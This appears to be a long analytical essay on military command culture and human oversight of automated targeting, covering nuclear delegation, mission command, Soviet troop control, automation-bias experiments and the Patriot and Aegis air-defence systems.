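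Nuclear weapons pose the hardest version of the delegation problem. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order their use and never to work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. His article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* offered a framework for working out how new nuclear states would handle it. The article distinguished assertive control, in which leaders keep tight hold of the weapons, from delegative control, in which the people who have the weapons can use them if the leaders die or communications fail. When command breaks down, an assertive system tends to fail safe, with no launch, while a delegative system tends to fail deadly, with a launch still possible.

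Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, keeps the distinction but objects to sorting countries into two groups. He argues that all nuclear states eventually delegate, but at different points. He also separates the authority to launch from the ability to do so. A British submarine crew can launch with what it has on board, whoever holds the authority. American engineers put coded locks on many weapons so that only people with the authority to use them could do so, though experts have always accepted that such locks only delay an unauthorised user.

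Narang suspects that Pakistan holds its nuclear weapons tightly in peacetime but would hand over the ability to use them early in a crisis, for fear that India would cut communications with its forces. China seems to wait until very late in a war to do the same. These are inferences from open sources about closely guarded secrets. But the worry applies to any centralised force with fragile communications, which may have to delegate the decision suddenly to people who have had little practice in making it.

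### From Jena to the 2019 Army manual

In October 1806 Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. Reformers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst blamed the defeat partly on an officer corps that nobles entered by right of birth. From 1808 candidates had to show knowledge and education, and in 1810 the reformers opened a new war school in Berlin. These changes produced officers to whom a superior might reasonably leave a decision, though they did not yet amount to mission command.

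Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, had a practical reason to leave more decisions to subordinates. Railways let him move armies too large for one person to see, and the telegraph reached headquarters more easily than it reached troops on the march. He held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In his 1869 guidance, he told senior commanders to order no more than was strictly necessary.

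Letting subordinates act on their own initiative had mixed results. At Spicheren in August 1870 a Prussian division commander, Georg von Kameke, attacked an entire French corps in a strong position, having mistaken it for a rearguard. Neighbouring units marched towards the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, and together they forced the French back. Nearly 5,000 Germans were killed, wounded or missing, compared with about 4,000 French. Kameke had started a battle that Moltke had not planned, and the units that joined him rescued it. The army wrote the principle into its infantry regulations in 1888, and the name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", came into use in the arguments that followed. Muth writes in *A Crisis in Command and the Roots of the Problem* that the Prussians struggled for 30 years before they had absorbed the principle.

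Muth credits schooling for much of what came next. In his account, American instructors at the staff college in Fort Leavenworth graded officers against an approved solution, while German students defended their own solutions to instructors who expected argument. Other historians dispute much of this. Schifferle (2016), in a review of *Command Culture*, points to a significant revisionist school that interprets the evidence very differently, and Roche, in *Critique of the portrayal of the Prussian Cadet Corps*, finds fundamental flaws in Muth's chapter on German cadets. Even if Muth described the classrooms correctly, he compared only two armies, which differed in much besides their schools, and the army with the supposedly better schools lost the war.

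The German case also shows how narrow a freedom to disagree can be. Officers who argued freely about how to take a hill mostly obeyed criminal orders in the occupied east. Judging human control over targeting by how freely officers discuss tactics could therefore miss whether any of them would refuse a strike. Command also became more centralised at the top from December 1941, when Hitler took over the army himself and increasingly forbade local retreats, though the manuals and training changed little.

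*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes how the American generals William DePuy and Donn Starry came to the idea by studying outnumbered German units that had fought the Soviet army on the Eastern Front. NATO also expected to be outnumbered, and it expected the enemy to jam its radios. The U.S. Army's main field manual of 1982 therefore made initiative one of its four tenets and called for orders that state what to do without prescribing how. Another tenet, synchronisation, limits initiative, because units that must act at the same moment cannot each choose when to act.

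In April 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a white paper that made mission command a goal for all the services. Jensen and Kwon see this change as a lesson from Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control had failed to keep pace with events. New Army doctrine followed in 2019, with seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Muth wrote that the US Army had missed the essence of the German system, which was that subordinates could criticise superiors without fear of repercussions.

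*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017), a National Defense University article, disputes the claim in an Army manual of the period that the patterns of military history point to the advantages of mission command. It argues that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple won empires by taking choices away from the men in the ranks, and that Gustavus Adolphus later did the same with massed muskets. Hill and Niemi add that General Custer was exercising mission command when he led his men to destruction at the Little Bighorn.

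The ancient examples are weaker evidence than they might seem, because soldiers in a phalanx stood shoulder to shoulder, whereas Moltke had to command army corps a day's march apart. Few supporters of mission command want every rifleman to choose his own direction. Hill and Niemi are more convincing on the Cuban missile crisis, when a ship's captain enforcing the blockade could have started a nuclear war and no government would have let him act on his own judgement. They conclude that control becomes more centralised when strategic risk is high, problems are difficult and operations are few, and less centralised when decisions must be fast, communications are poor and many operations run at once.

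For AI targeting, some factors on that list favour centralised command and others favour decentralised command. The strategic risk of a strike beside a school is a reason to have a general decide, while the volume of a thousand targets a day is a reason to delegate to captains. Hill and Niemi expected automation to move human control upward, because a lieutenant could not intervene usefully in a swarm of machines that coordinate faster than anyone can think. Their forecast was made from first principles and assumes that the links to headquarters survive. The 2019 doctrine partly addresses their objection by directing commanders to keep tighter control when, for example, a team is inexperienced or the rules of engagement are restrictive.

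### Soviet troop control

Soviet officers called command *upravlenie voiskami*, usually translated as "troop control", and regarded it as a science. Staffs calculated the "correlation of forces", a numerical comparison of the two sides, and used tables of norms to find how many guns an attack needed or how long a column would take to cross a bridge. Junior commanders mostly carried out rehearsed drills, but senior ones, who commanded armies and groups of armies, had considerably more discretion.

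Planners had reduced so much of command to calculation that computers were an obvious next step. *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972), by V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, examined which parts of a commander's decision a machine could take over. By the early 1980s the Soviet army was introducing Manevr, an automated command system that carried reports and orders between headquarters. China's People's Liberation Army, which had modelled much of its early organisation on the Soviet army's, inherited part of this outlook.

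Distrust of subordinates explains some of the Soviet enthusiasm for automating command. A computer at army headquarters let a general check a regiment's figures and correct its commander more quickly. But Soviet planners also expected nuclear strikes to leave them very little time, and they commanded short-service conscripts with few experienced sergeants. An army in that position might automate even if its generals trusted their subordinates. Generals still relied on subordinates for the data, and a computer would process misleading figures in the same way as accurate ones. Soviet military newspapers regularly complained of *ochkovtiratelstvo*, "eyewash", meaning reports that officers had polished for their superiors.

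Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985, extended the same impulse to nuclear command. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing in part on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear communications. The leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

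Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but according to Hoffman the leadership rejected it. Yarynich defended the semi-automatic version as a safety measure, arguing that a leader who knew retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing. In Feaver's terms, control was assertive until the leaders were probably dead and delegative afterwards, with sensor readings triggering the change.

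The leaders feared losing control of their missiles in an American first strike, but they still preferred a human crew to a machine alone. That crew might have had little control, however. They would have had only a few readings, a dead telephone and standing orders, and they could not have reached anyone who might have told them there was a mistake.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported an American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

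Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and he knew its weaknesses because he had worked on it as an engineer. Ground radars, an independent source, showed nothing as the minutes passed. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and that another officer on that shift might have passed the warning on as real.

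The incident is good evidence that one informed person can stop a machine's error inside a highly centralised organisation, but it is very little help in estimating how often that would happen. Petrov could not launch anything, and officers above him might have doubted the warning too. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. By his own account, rewarding him would have meant blaming the people who had built the system. An officer who heard about that would have learned that being right could still lead to a reprimand.

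### Experiments with hierarchical and flat teams

Laboratory experiments can, up to a point, repeat the same situation under different chains of command, which is impossible with historical events. In the 2000s researchers working with the Pentagon built ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players try to work out who will attack what, where and when in an invented terrorist plot. Each player receives four of the game's 68 clues, two at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten, and nobody can solve the plot alone.

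*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* compared two ways of organising a group. The hierarchy had a leader, four team leaders and twelve analysts. Each team worked on one of four questions and could use only its own shared screen, while the leader at the top could see all four screens. The "edge" organisation, a flat group that spreads information and decisions to its outermost members, had no leader, and every player could use every screen. In both, players could send single clues to anyone. The 68 participants were mostly graduate students at an American university, all of whom had served in the military or government. They formed four groups, and each group played four times.

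Players in flat teams answered about nine minutes sooner on average than players in hierarchies, in games that lasted up to 65 minutes. They scored 0.69 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.66 in the hierarchies, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The delay arose in hierarchies where players could send each other "postcards" with their current theory of the plot, as well as clues. Half the groups had postcards, though in a hierarchy these could go only to an immediate superior or subordinate. Postcards made answers more accurate in both kinds of team. They did not slow the flat teams, but hierarchies with postcards took about 14 minutes longer than hierarchies without. When players exchanged only clues, the two forms were about equally fast, but this comparison is shaky because the flat group consisted of doctoral students in information science and the hierarchical one of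 students with special operations or intelligence backgrounds.

Two groups switched form halfway through, which gives a cleaner test. The group that went from flat to hierarchical slowed down by more than 20 minutes between its second and third games, while the group that went from hierarchical to flat sped up by about a quarter of an hour. But the rewards also differed between the two forms. Players in a hierarchy earned individual recognition only if their leader solved the plot first, so they had good reason to keep sending the leader clues before they answered.

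In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen used ELICIT records from seven sites, including Singapore, Portugal and the US military academy at West Point, to map who had actually sent information to whom. Both the hierarchical and the "flat" teams resembled a star, with messages converging on a central point. At five of the seven sites, the flat teams were more star-like than the hierarchies. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the puzzle caused this, because it has one fixed answer and rewards whoever gathers all the pieces, so teams without a leader apparently created their own hub.

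Even in a short laboratory game, the teams' actual structure came to differ from the formal one. For targeting, the results mainly concern how quickly a team pools what it knows. Players never had to reject a wrong answer from software, because no software in the game offered one. One smaller finding is relevant to the case for leaving decisions to senior people. Participants with more years of work experience answered slightly faster and were slightly more often wrong, although experience accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in either speed or accuracy.

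## When people accept or reject a machine's advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have given people wrong advice from a machine and counted how often they act on it. The early studies were mostly about aviation, because airline pilots had automated aids long before targeting staffs did. Later studies used military tasks. Some of the experiments are relevant to command culture because they test whether people check more carefully when they are accountable for the result, or when a colleague is watching the same screen.

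### Commission, omission and calibrated trust

A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, without checking it or despite evidence against it. In the warehouse case, the software might label the furniture workshop as the drone store, and the analyst might nominate it as a target even though last week's photograph shows chairs stacked in the yard. A person makes an error of omission by missing something because the machine gave no alert. If the software tracks only vehicles and a group of schoolchildren arrives on foot, an analyst who waits for alerts will miss them.

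Requiring a commander's approval guards mainly against errors of commission, because the commander can examine a recommendation before acting on it. When the software misses something, the commander has no recommendation to examine.

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting automation that works, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Writers on military automation often cite the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of misuse, and the cruiser USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of disuse. The third, abuse, is when managers or designers automate a task without regard to the people who must work with the machine. A headquarters that demands a decision every 72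 seconds and then blames the approver for a wrong one would be an example of abuse.

John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a system matches how reliable it is in that situation. Suppose target-recognition software is right 95 per cent of the time about tanks in open desert and 65 per cent of the time about lorries in a town. If the two kinds of case are equally common, an officer who follows the software 80 per cent of the time in both places relies on it the right amount on average, but rejects too much good advice in the desert and accepts too much bad advice in the town.

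### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, a psychologist in Chicago, studied automation bias with NASA researchers in the 1990s. *Automation*, her final report to the agency, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

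On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without the aid. The aid helped with ordinary events but made people worse at handling the events it got wrong. A force that judged targeting software by average accuracy could see the improvement and miss the new errors, especially if they involved unusual buildings, such as a school inside an old military boundary.

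The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. It was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, but they guessed about 81 and 82 per cent. They still relied on it too much when they were busy. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, and pressing a wrong button had no consequences for them, so the error rates may not carry over to officers. Even so, the gap between their stated trust and their behaviour is a reason for caution about surveys that simply ask officers how far they trust AI.

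### West Point cadets and the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this question using a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Each person had a few seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide and give an answer. Most then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

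Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. The estimated risk was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

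These two pairs of figures differ mainly because the researchers divided by different totals. For the lower pair, they seem to have counted every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The cadets made 20 errors in 516 such trials. The higher pair comes from the model, which was based only on trials with wrong advice. If the advice was wrong in about half of the 516 trials, 20 errors in 258 trials gives 7.8 per cent, close to the model's figure. The higher pair is the relevant one for judging how often wrong advice misleads people. In both pairs, cadets erred less than half as often as the public.

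The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This is doubtful, because they seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, even when that answer already agreed with it. The cadets' 44.4 per cent amounts to 229 trials, and the advice was correct in only about 258. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in most of those 229 trials their first answer was probably already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

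The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. The public scored only 52 per cent on the practice aircraft, close to chance for a choice between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer. Cadets also changed their answers much less often than the public when the adviser was human, which suggests confidence in their own judgement more than a special understanding of AI. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, and in that model the scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. But five practice aircraft measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the difference between the groups.

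The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aeroplane does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is fair. They also argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably changed little, which is harder to accept. It is unclear which way a newer public sample would move the result. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

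That curve does not measure automation bias directly, because a switch can be towards the right answer. But RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in health care, where people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on decision-support systems most, while novices and experts were better calibrated. A short course on AI might therefore make officers more likely to over-rely on it than no course would.

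West Point selects its students, teaches them about AI and trains them for war, and the experiment cannot separate these influences. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers invited took part. The results fit the view that military education helps, but they do not establish it.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young people in the public sample made almost no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, but in this experiment the advice was right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to the description and not to a difference in accuracy. In a real headquarters, that description would come from the manufacturer or the people who bought the system.

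### Israeli personnel and Australian trainees

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found a different tendency in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which they rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information eliminated that gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

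This counts against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine more than to a person, but it does not show how many wrong strikes soldiers would stop. For example, if participants approved 80 per cent of the wrong strikes proposed by an officer and 70 per cent of those proposed by the software, they would be averse to the software but still approve most of its mistakes.

The effect of explanation is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, it led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which should help them reject bad ones. But it also narrowed the gap in approvals, and a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the extra strikes are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely. In the warehouse case, a good explanation would show the date of the photograph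 and the source of the label. A fluent paragraph about why the building looks suspicious might persuade people without helping them judge the recommendation.

One reader commenting on Schneier's post cites the paper's tables and lists vengefulness towards the adversary among the traits associated with higher strike approval. If that is right, approval may depend on who is deciding as well as on the information displayed. Another commenter asks whether people behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, a problem for every experiment of this kind.

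An Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no detectable influence in either direction. Each of 81 trainee officers watched 12 video clips while playing a gunner who protects colleagues with a remote weapon from 500 metres away. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainee chose whether to shoot. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, some of them deliberately wrong.

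The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly, but the object in the stranger's hand made a large difference. If one reads the coefficients for the sharper version of the rifle-and-camera clips as an ordinary logistic model, trainees chose correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger held a rifle and about three times in ten when he held a camera. Many trainees apparently shot the man with the camera, even when the label was correct.

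Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The researchers also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Both sides in the argument about command can use this result. A gunner who looks at the scene may be hard to mislead with a wrong label, which favours leaving decisions to people close to the action. But he may also ignore a correct label when he misjudges what he sees. A general at headquarters cannot see the scene directly, so he depends much more on what the software displays.

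### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were experienced officers, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Each student read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Details such as the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilian deaths varied at random.

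On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. That difference is about a third of one step on the five-point scale they used. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, with trust falling to 0.47 in the scenarios with the highest death toll. Officers also trusted systems under national or international regulation more than unregulated ones.

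Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer uncritically to machines. Kahn and colleagues similarly read his earlier work, including a survey of cadets he conducted with Robert Sparrow, as showing that soldiers accepted AI in theory but were conservative about its use and oversight. These findings help show what officers want from a system before they adopt it. They are weak evidence of how an approver would handle a recommendation after reviewing dozens of others that night, because nobody in the survey had to accept or reject one. Skitka's students also expressed limited confidence in their aid, but then followed most of its false instructions.

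### Being held to account

People who favour keeping strike decisions at senior levels often argue that those who must answer for a strike will judge it more carefully. Skitka's group tested a similar idea in 2000 and found that students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than other students. According to RAND, greater proficiency in AI, by contrast, does not reliably reduce the bias.

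*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students used an automated aid in a simulated combat identification task. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time for some students and 60 per cent for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable.

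The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the flights, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and fly better for other reasons.

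One plausible explanation is that accountability helps most when people start with none. A student in a laboratory has little to lose, so the prospect of an interview makes them concentrate harder. A pilot already has passengers and a licence to think about, and an officer who approves strikes is probably more like the pilot. If so, moving a decision from a colonel to a general because the general is more accountable may not lead to much more care, unless the colonel had not been held accountable at all.

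The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. A captain whose superior posts a daily strike count is accountable for how many targets are struck. In Skitka's experiments, accountability helped when people had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. An army could copy this by asking officers to justify a random sample of their approvals and refusals.

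Fear of blame can also lead people to accept or reject a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action, which would encourage a worried officer to refuse. Dobos and colleagues describe an opposite pressure called moral buffering, in which a person can share the guilt with a machine by deferring to it. If an inquiry accepts "the system recommended it" as a defence, more accountability gives officers another reason to follow the system. The students who felt that the aid had taken over their responsibility made more errors, which suggests that this danger is real.

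### A second pair of eyes

Armed forces often reassure critics that several people look at a target before anyone attacks it. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 two-person crews with 48 one-person crews, made up of 144 students in total. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and also did multiplication problems. As before, the automated aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

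Adding a second crew member made no significant difference. Averaged over all crews, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent. If two people had checked independently, and each had let through 54 per cent of the wrong instructions, a pair would have followed only about 29 per cent, or fewer than two of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, a difference that large would very probably have shown up, but a small benefit might not have.

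A parallel NASA study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but had no solo pilots for comparison.

Several things could have cancelled the advantage of having two crew members. Both read the same display, the co-pilot was busy, and people tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

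If the members of a targeting staff all read the same summary, another signature on a file does not necessarily add a check. They would probably do better than the student crews if each had separate evidence, such as a fresh photograph for the analyst and the no-strike list for the lawyer, and if each recorded a view before seeing the others'. The students did not have separate evidence, so their failure does not show that a well-organised staff would also fail.

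Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Students who heard the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who learned about automation bias, the errors it causes and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that the training on bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Ordering officers to check every target may therefore achieve less than teaching them how others have gone wrong, and neither is likely to help them notice what the software has left out.

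### Do hierarchical cultures rely more on automation?

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used the term "power distance" for the extent to which people with less power accept that others have more. In a country with high power distance, junior employees expect to receive instructions and seldom contradict a boss. They may not be as reluctant to contradict a computer.

In 1997, Paul Sherman, Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt surveyed 5,879 airline pilots in 12 countries about cockpit automation. Enthusiasm for automation differed greatly between countries, and these differences were on average about four times as large as those between airlines in the same country. Pilots from countries with higher power distance tended to be more favourable to automation and more willing to rely on it.

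The pilots answered a questionnaire, and nobody observed whether the more enthusiastic ones caught fewer errors. Airlines in some countries may also have required pilots to use automation as much as possible, so pilots who reported relying on it may have been describing company policy.

Shih-Yi Chien and colleagues went beyond attitudes in an experiment with participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, listed here from lowest to highest power distance on Hofstede's scale. Participants supervised simulated drones with automated target detection, while the researchers varied its reliability and the workload. People in the three countries began with different levels of trust but responded in broadly similar ways when the automation became less reliable or the workload increased. This suggests that experience with a system can influence people from different cultures, which is encouraging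 for anyone who wants to train a force out of automation bias.

None of this supports a confident prediction about a particular army. Power distance describes a country's whole population rather than the command culture of one service. An officer who would never contradict a general might willingly contradict a machine, particularly if the general distrusts it too. Lushenko notes that researchers still lack empirical evidence on how cultural differences affect military trust in AI.

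### How often wrong advice gets through

Results varied widely across the experiments that counted responses to wrong instructions or identifications. The percentages for students are the average number of wrong instructions they followed, divided by six.

| Experiment | Group | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, solo students | Usual instructions | 65% |
| Skitka, one- and two-person crews | Usual instructions | 64% |
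| Skitka, one- and two-person crews | Told they must verify | 55% |
| Skitka, one- and two-person crews | Taught about automation bias | 43% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young, university-educated public | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | 8% |

The design of the tasks probably explains much of the spread in results. Students in the cockpit were steering with a joystick when an instruction appeared, and had not yet formed an opinion. Cadets had only one aircraft to look at and had already given an answer. If that is the reason, a force could reduce commission errors by hiding the software's label until the analyst has recorded their own. This would take longer, and it would not suit a system that nominates targets nobody was looking for.

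These figures are only a rough guide to the stop rate, because following wrong advice less often does not necessarily mean correcting it more often. A cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and whose adviser agreed, counted as not misled, even though the mistake would still have gone through.

The cadets' adviser was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a force would tolerate in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People who use software that is right 98 times in 100 get very little practice at spotting its errors. For this reason, the cadet experiment may well make human checking look better than it would be in service.

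No one in these experiments worked a long shift, either. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. The Australians watched about four minutes of video. Skitka's first group worked for a little over an hour, divided into eight flights. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. An approver on a twelve-hour shift may become careless or, after a few false alarms, more suspicious, but these studies cannot show which.

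Shereshevsky considers the number of targets that software can produce a more profound risk than automation bias, though he bases this on theory rather than experiment. He suggests that where a human-led process might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, software could produce fifty a day. Even if officers judged every one correctly, they could cause far more destruction than before without breaking the law, and measures of individual error would not capture that increase.

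For the question of command, the largest gap in these experiments is pressure from superiors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes over-reliance to users, technical design and organisations, and nearly all the experiments here concern users and design. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault rather than a biased operator. They suggest studying this with team experiments.

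None of the experiments described here varied the chain of command while giving people AI advice. The ELICIT researchers changed the team's structure but supplied no machine advice, and Skitka changed the size of the crew but not its lines of authority. A direct test would give the same mix of right and wrong recommendations to teams in which a senior officer decides and teams in which a junior officer decides. In half the teams of each kind, the superior would press for more strikes. The researchers would have to count the good targets each team rejected as well as the bad ones, and run the sessions long enough for people to get tired.

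## Patriot and Aegis: similar automation in two organisations

The closest thing to that test outside a laboratory is CSET's comparison of two American air-defence systems. The Army's Patriot is land-based, while the Navy's Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Both track aircraft and missiles on radar, help a crew decide which are hostile, and can fire by themselves. In the events below, they followed rules programmed by engineers, so neither was AI in today's sense, but their crews also had to decide whether to accept or question a machine's label. CSET compared the two because the Army and the Navy had given similar machines different defaults, training and crews.

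### The modes side by side

A "track" is an object that the radar is following. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Crew judge each track by its position, speed, emissions and IFF reply | The same |
| Identify automatically | One mode labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Three settings, usable singly or together: query aircraft in an area, label tracks, clear false tracks from the display |
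| Recommend a target | Semi-automatic mode ranks threats, and a person engages | "Auto SM" flags threats, and a person engages |
| Fire automatically | Automatic mode fires on tracks that meet set criteria unless a person halts it | "Auto-Special" does the same |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

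Patriot and Aegis differ more than the table suggests. An Aegis crew can automate the IFF queries in one area and still do the labelling themselves. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Army air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

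### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. It cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

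This history is in one respect better evidence than the comparison with the Navy, because the default reversed within a single service. The reversal took less than 20 years, and Hawley mentions no change in who commanded whom. An army can apparently change how much its crews rely on a machine without making its command more or less centralised.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado with two men aboard was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired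 in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both airmen.

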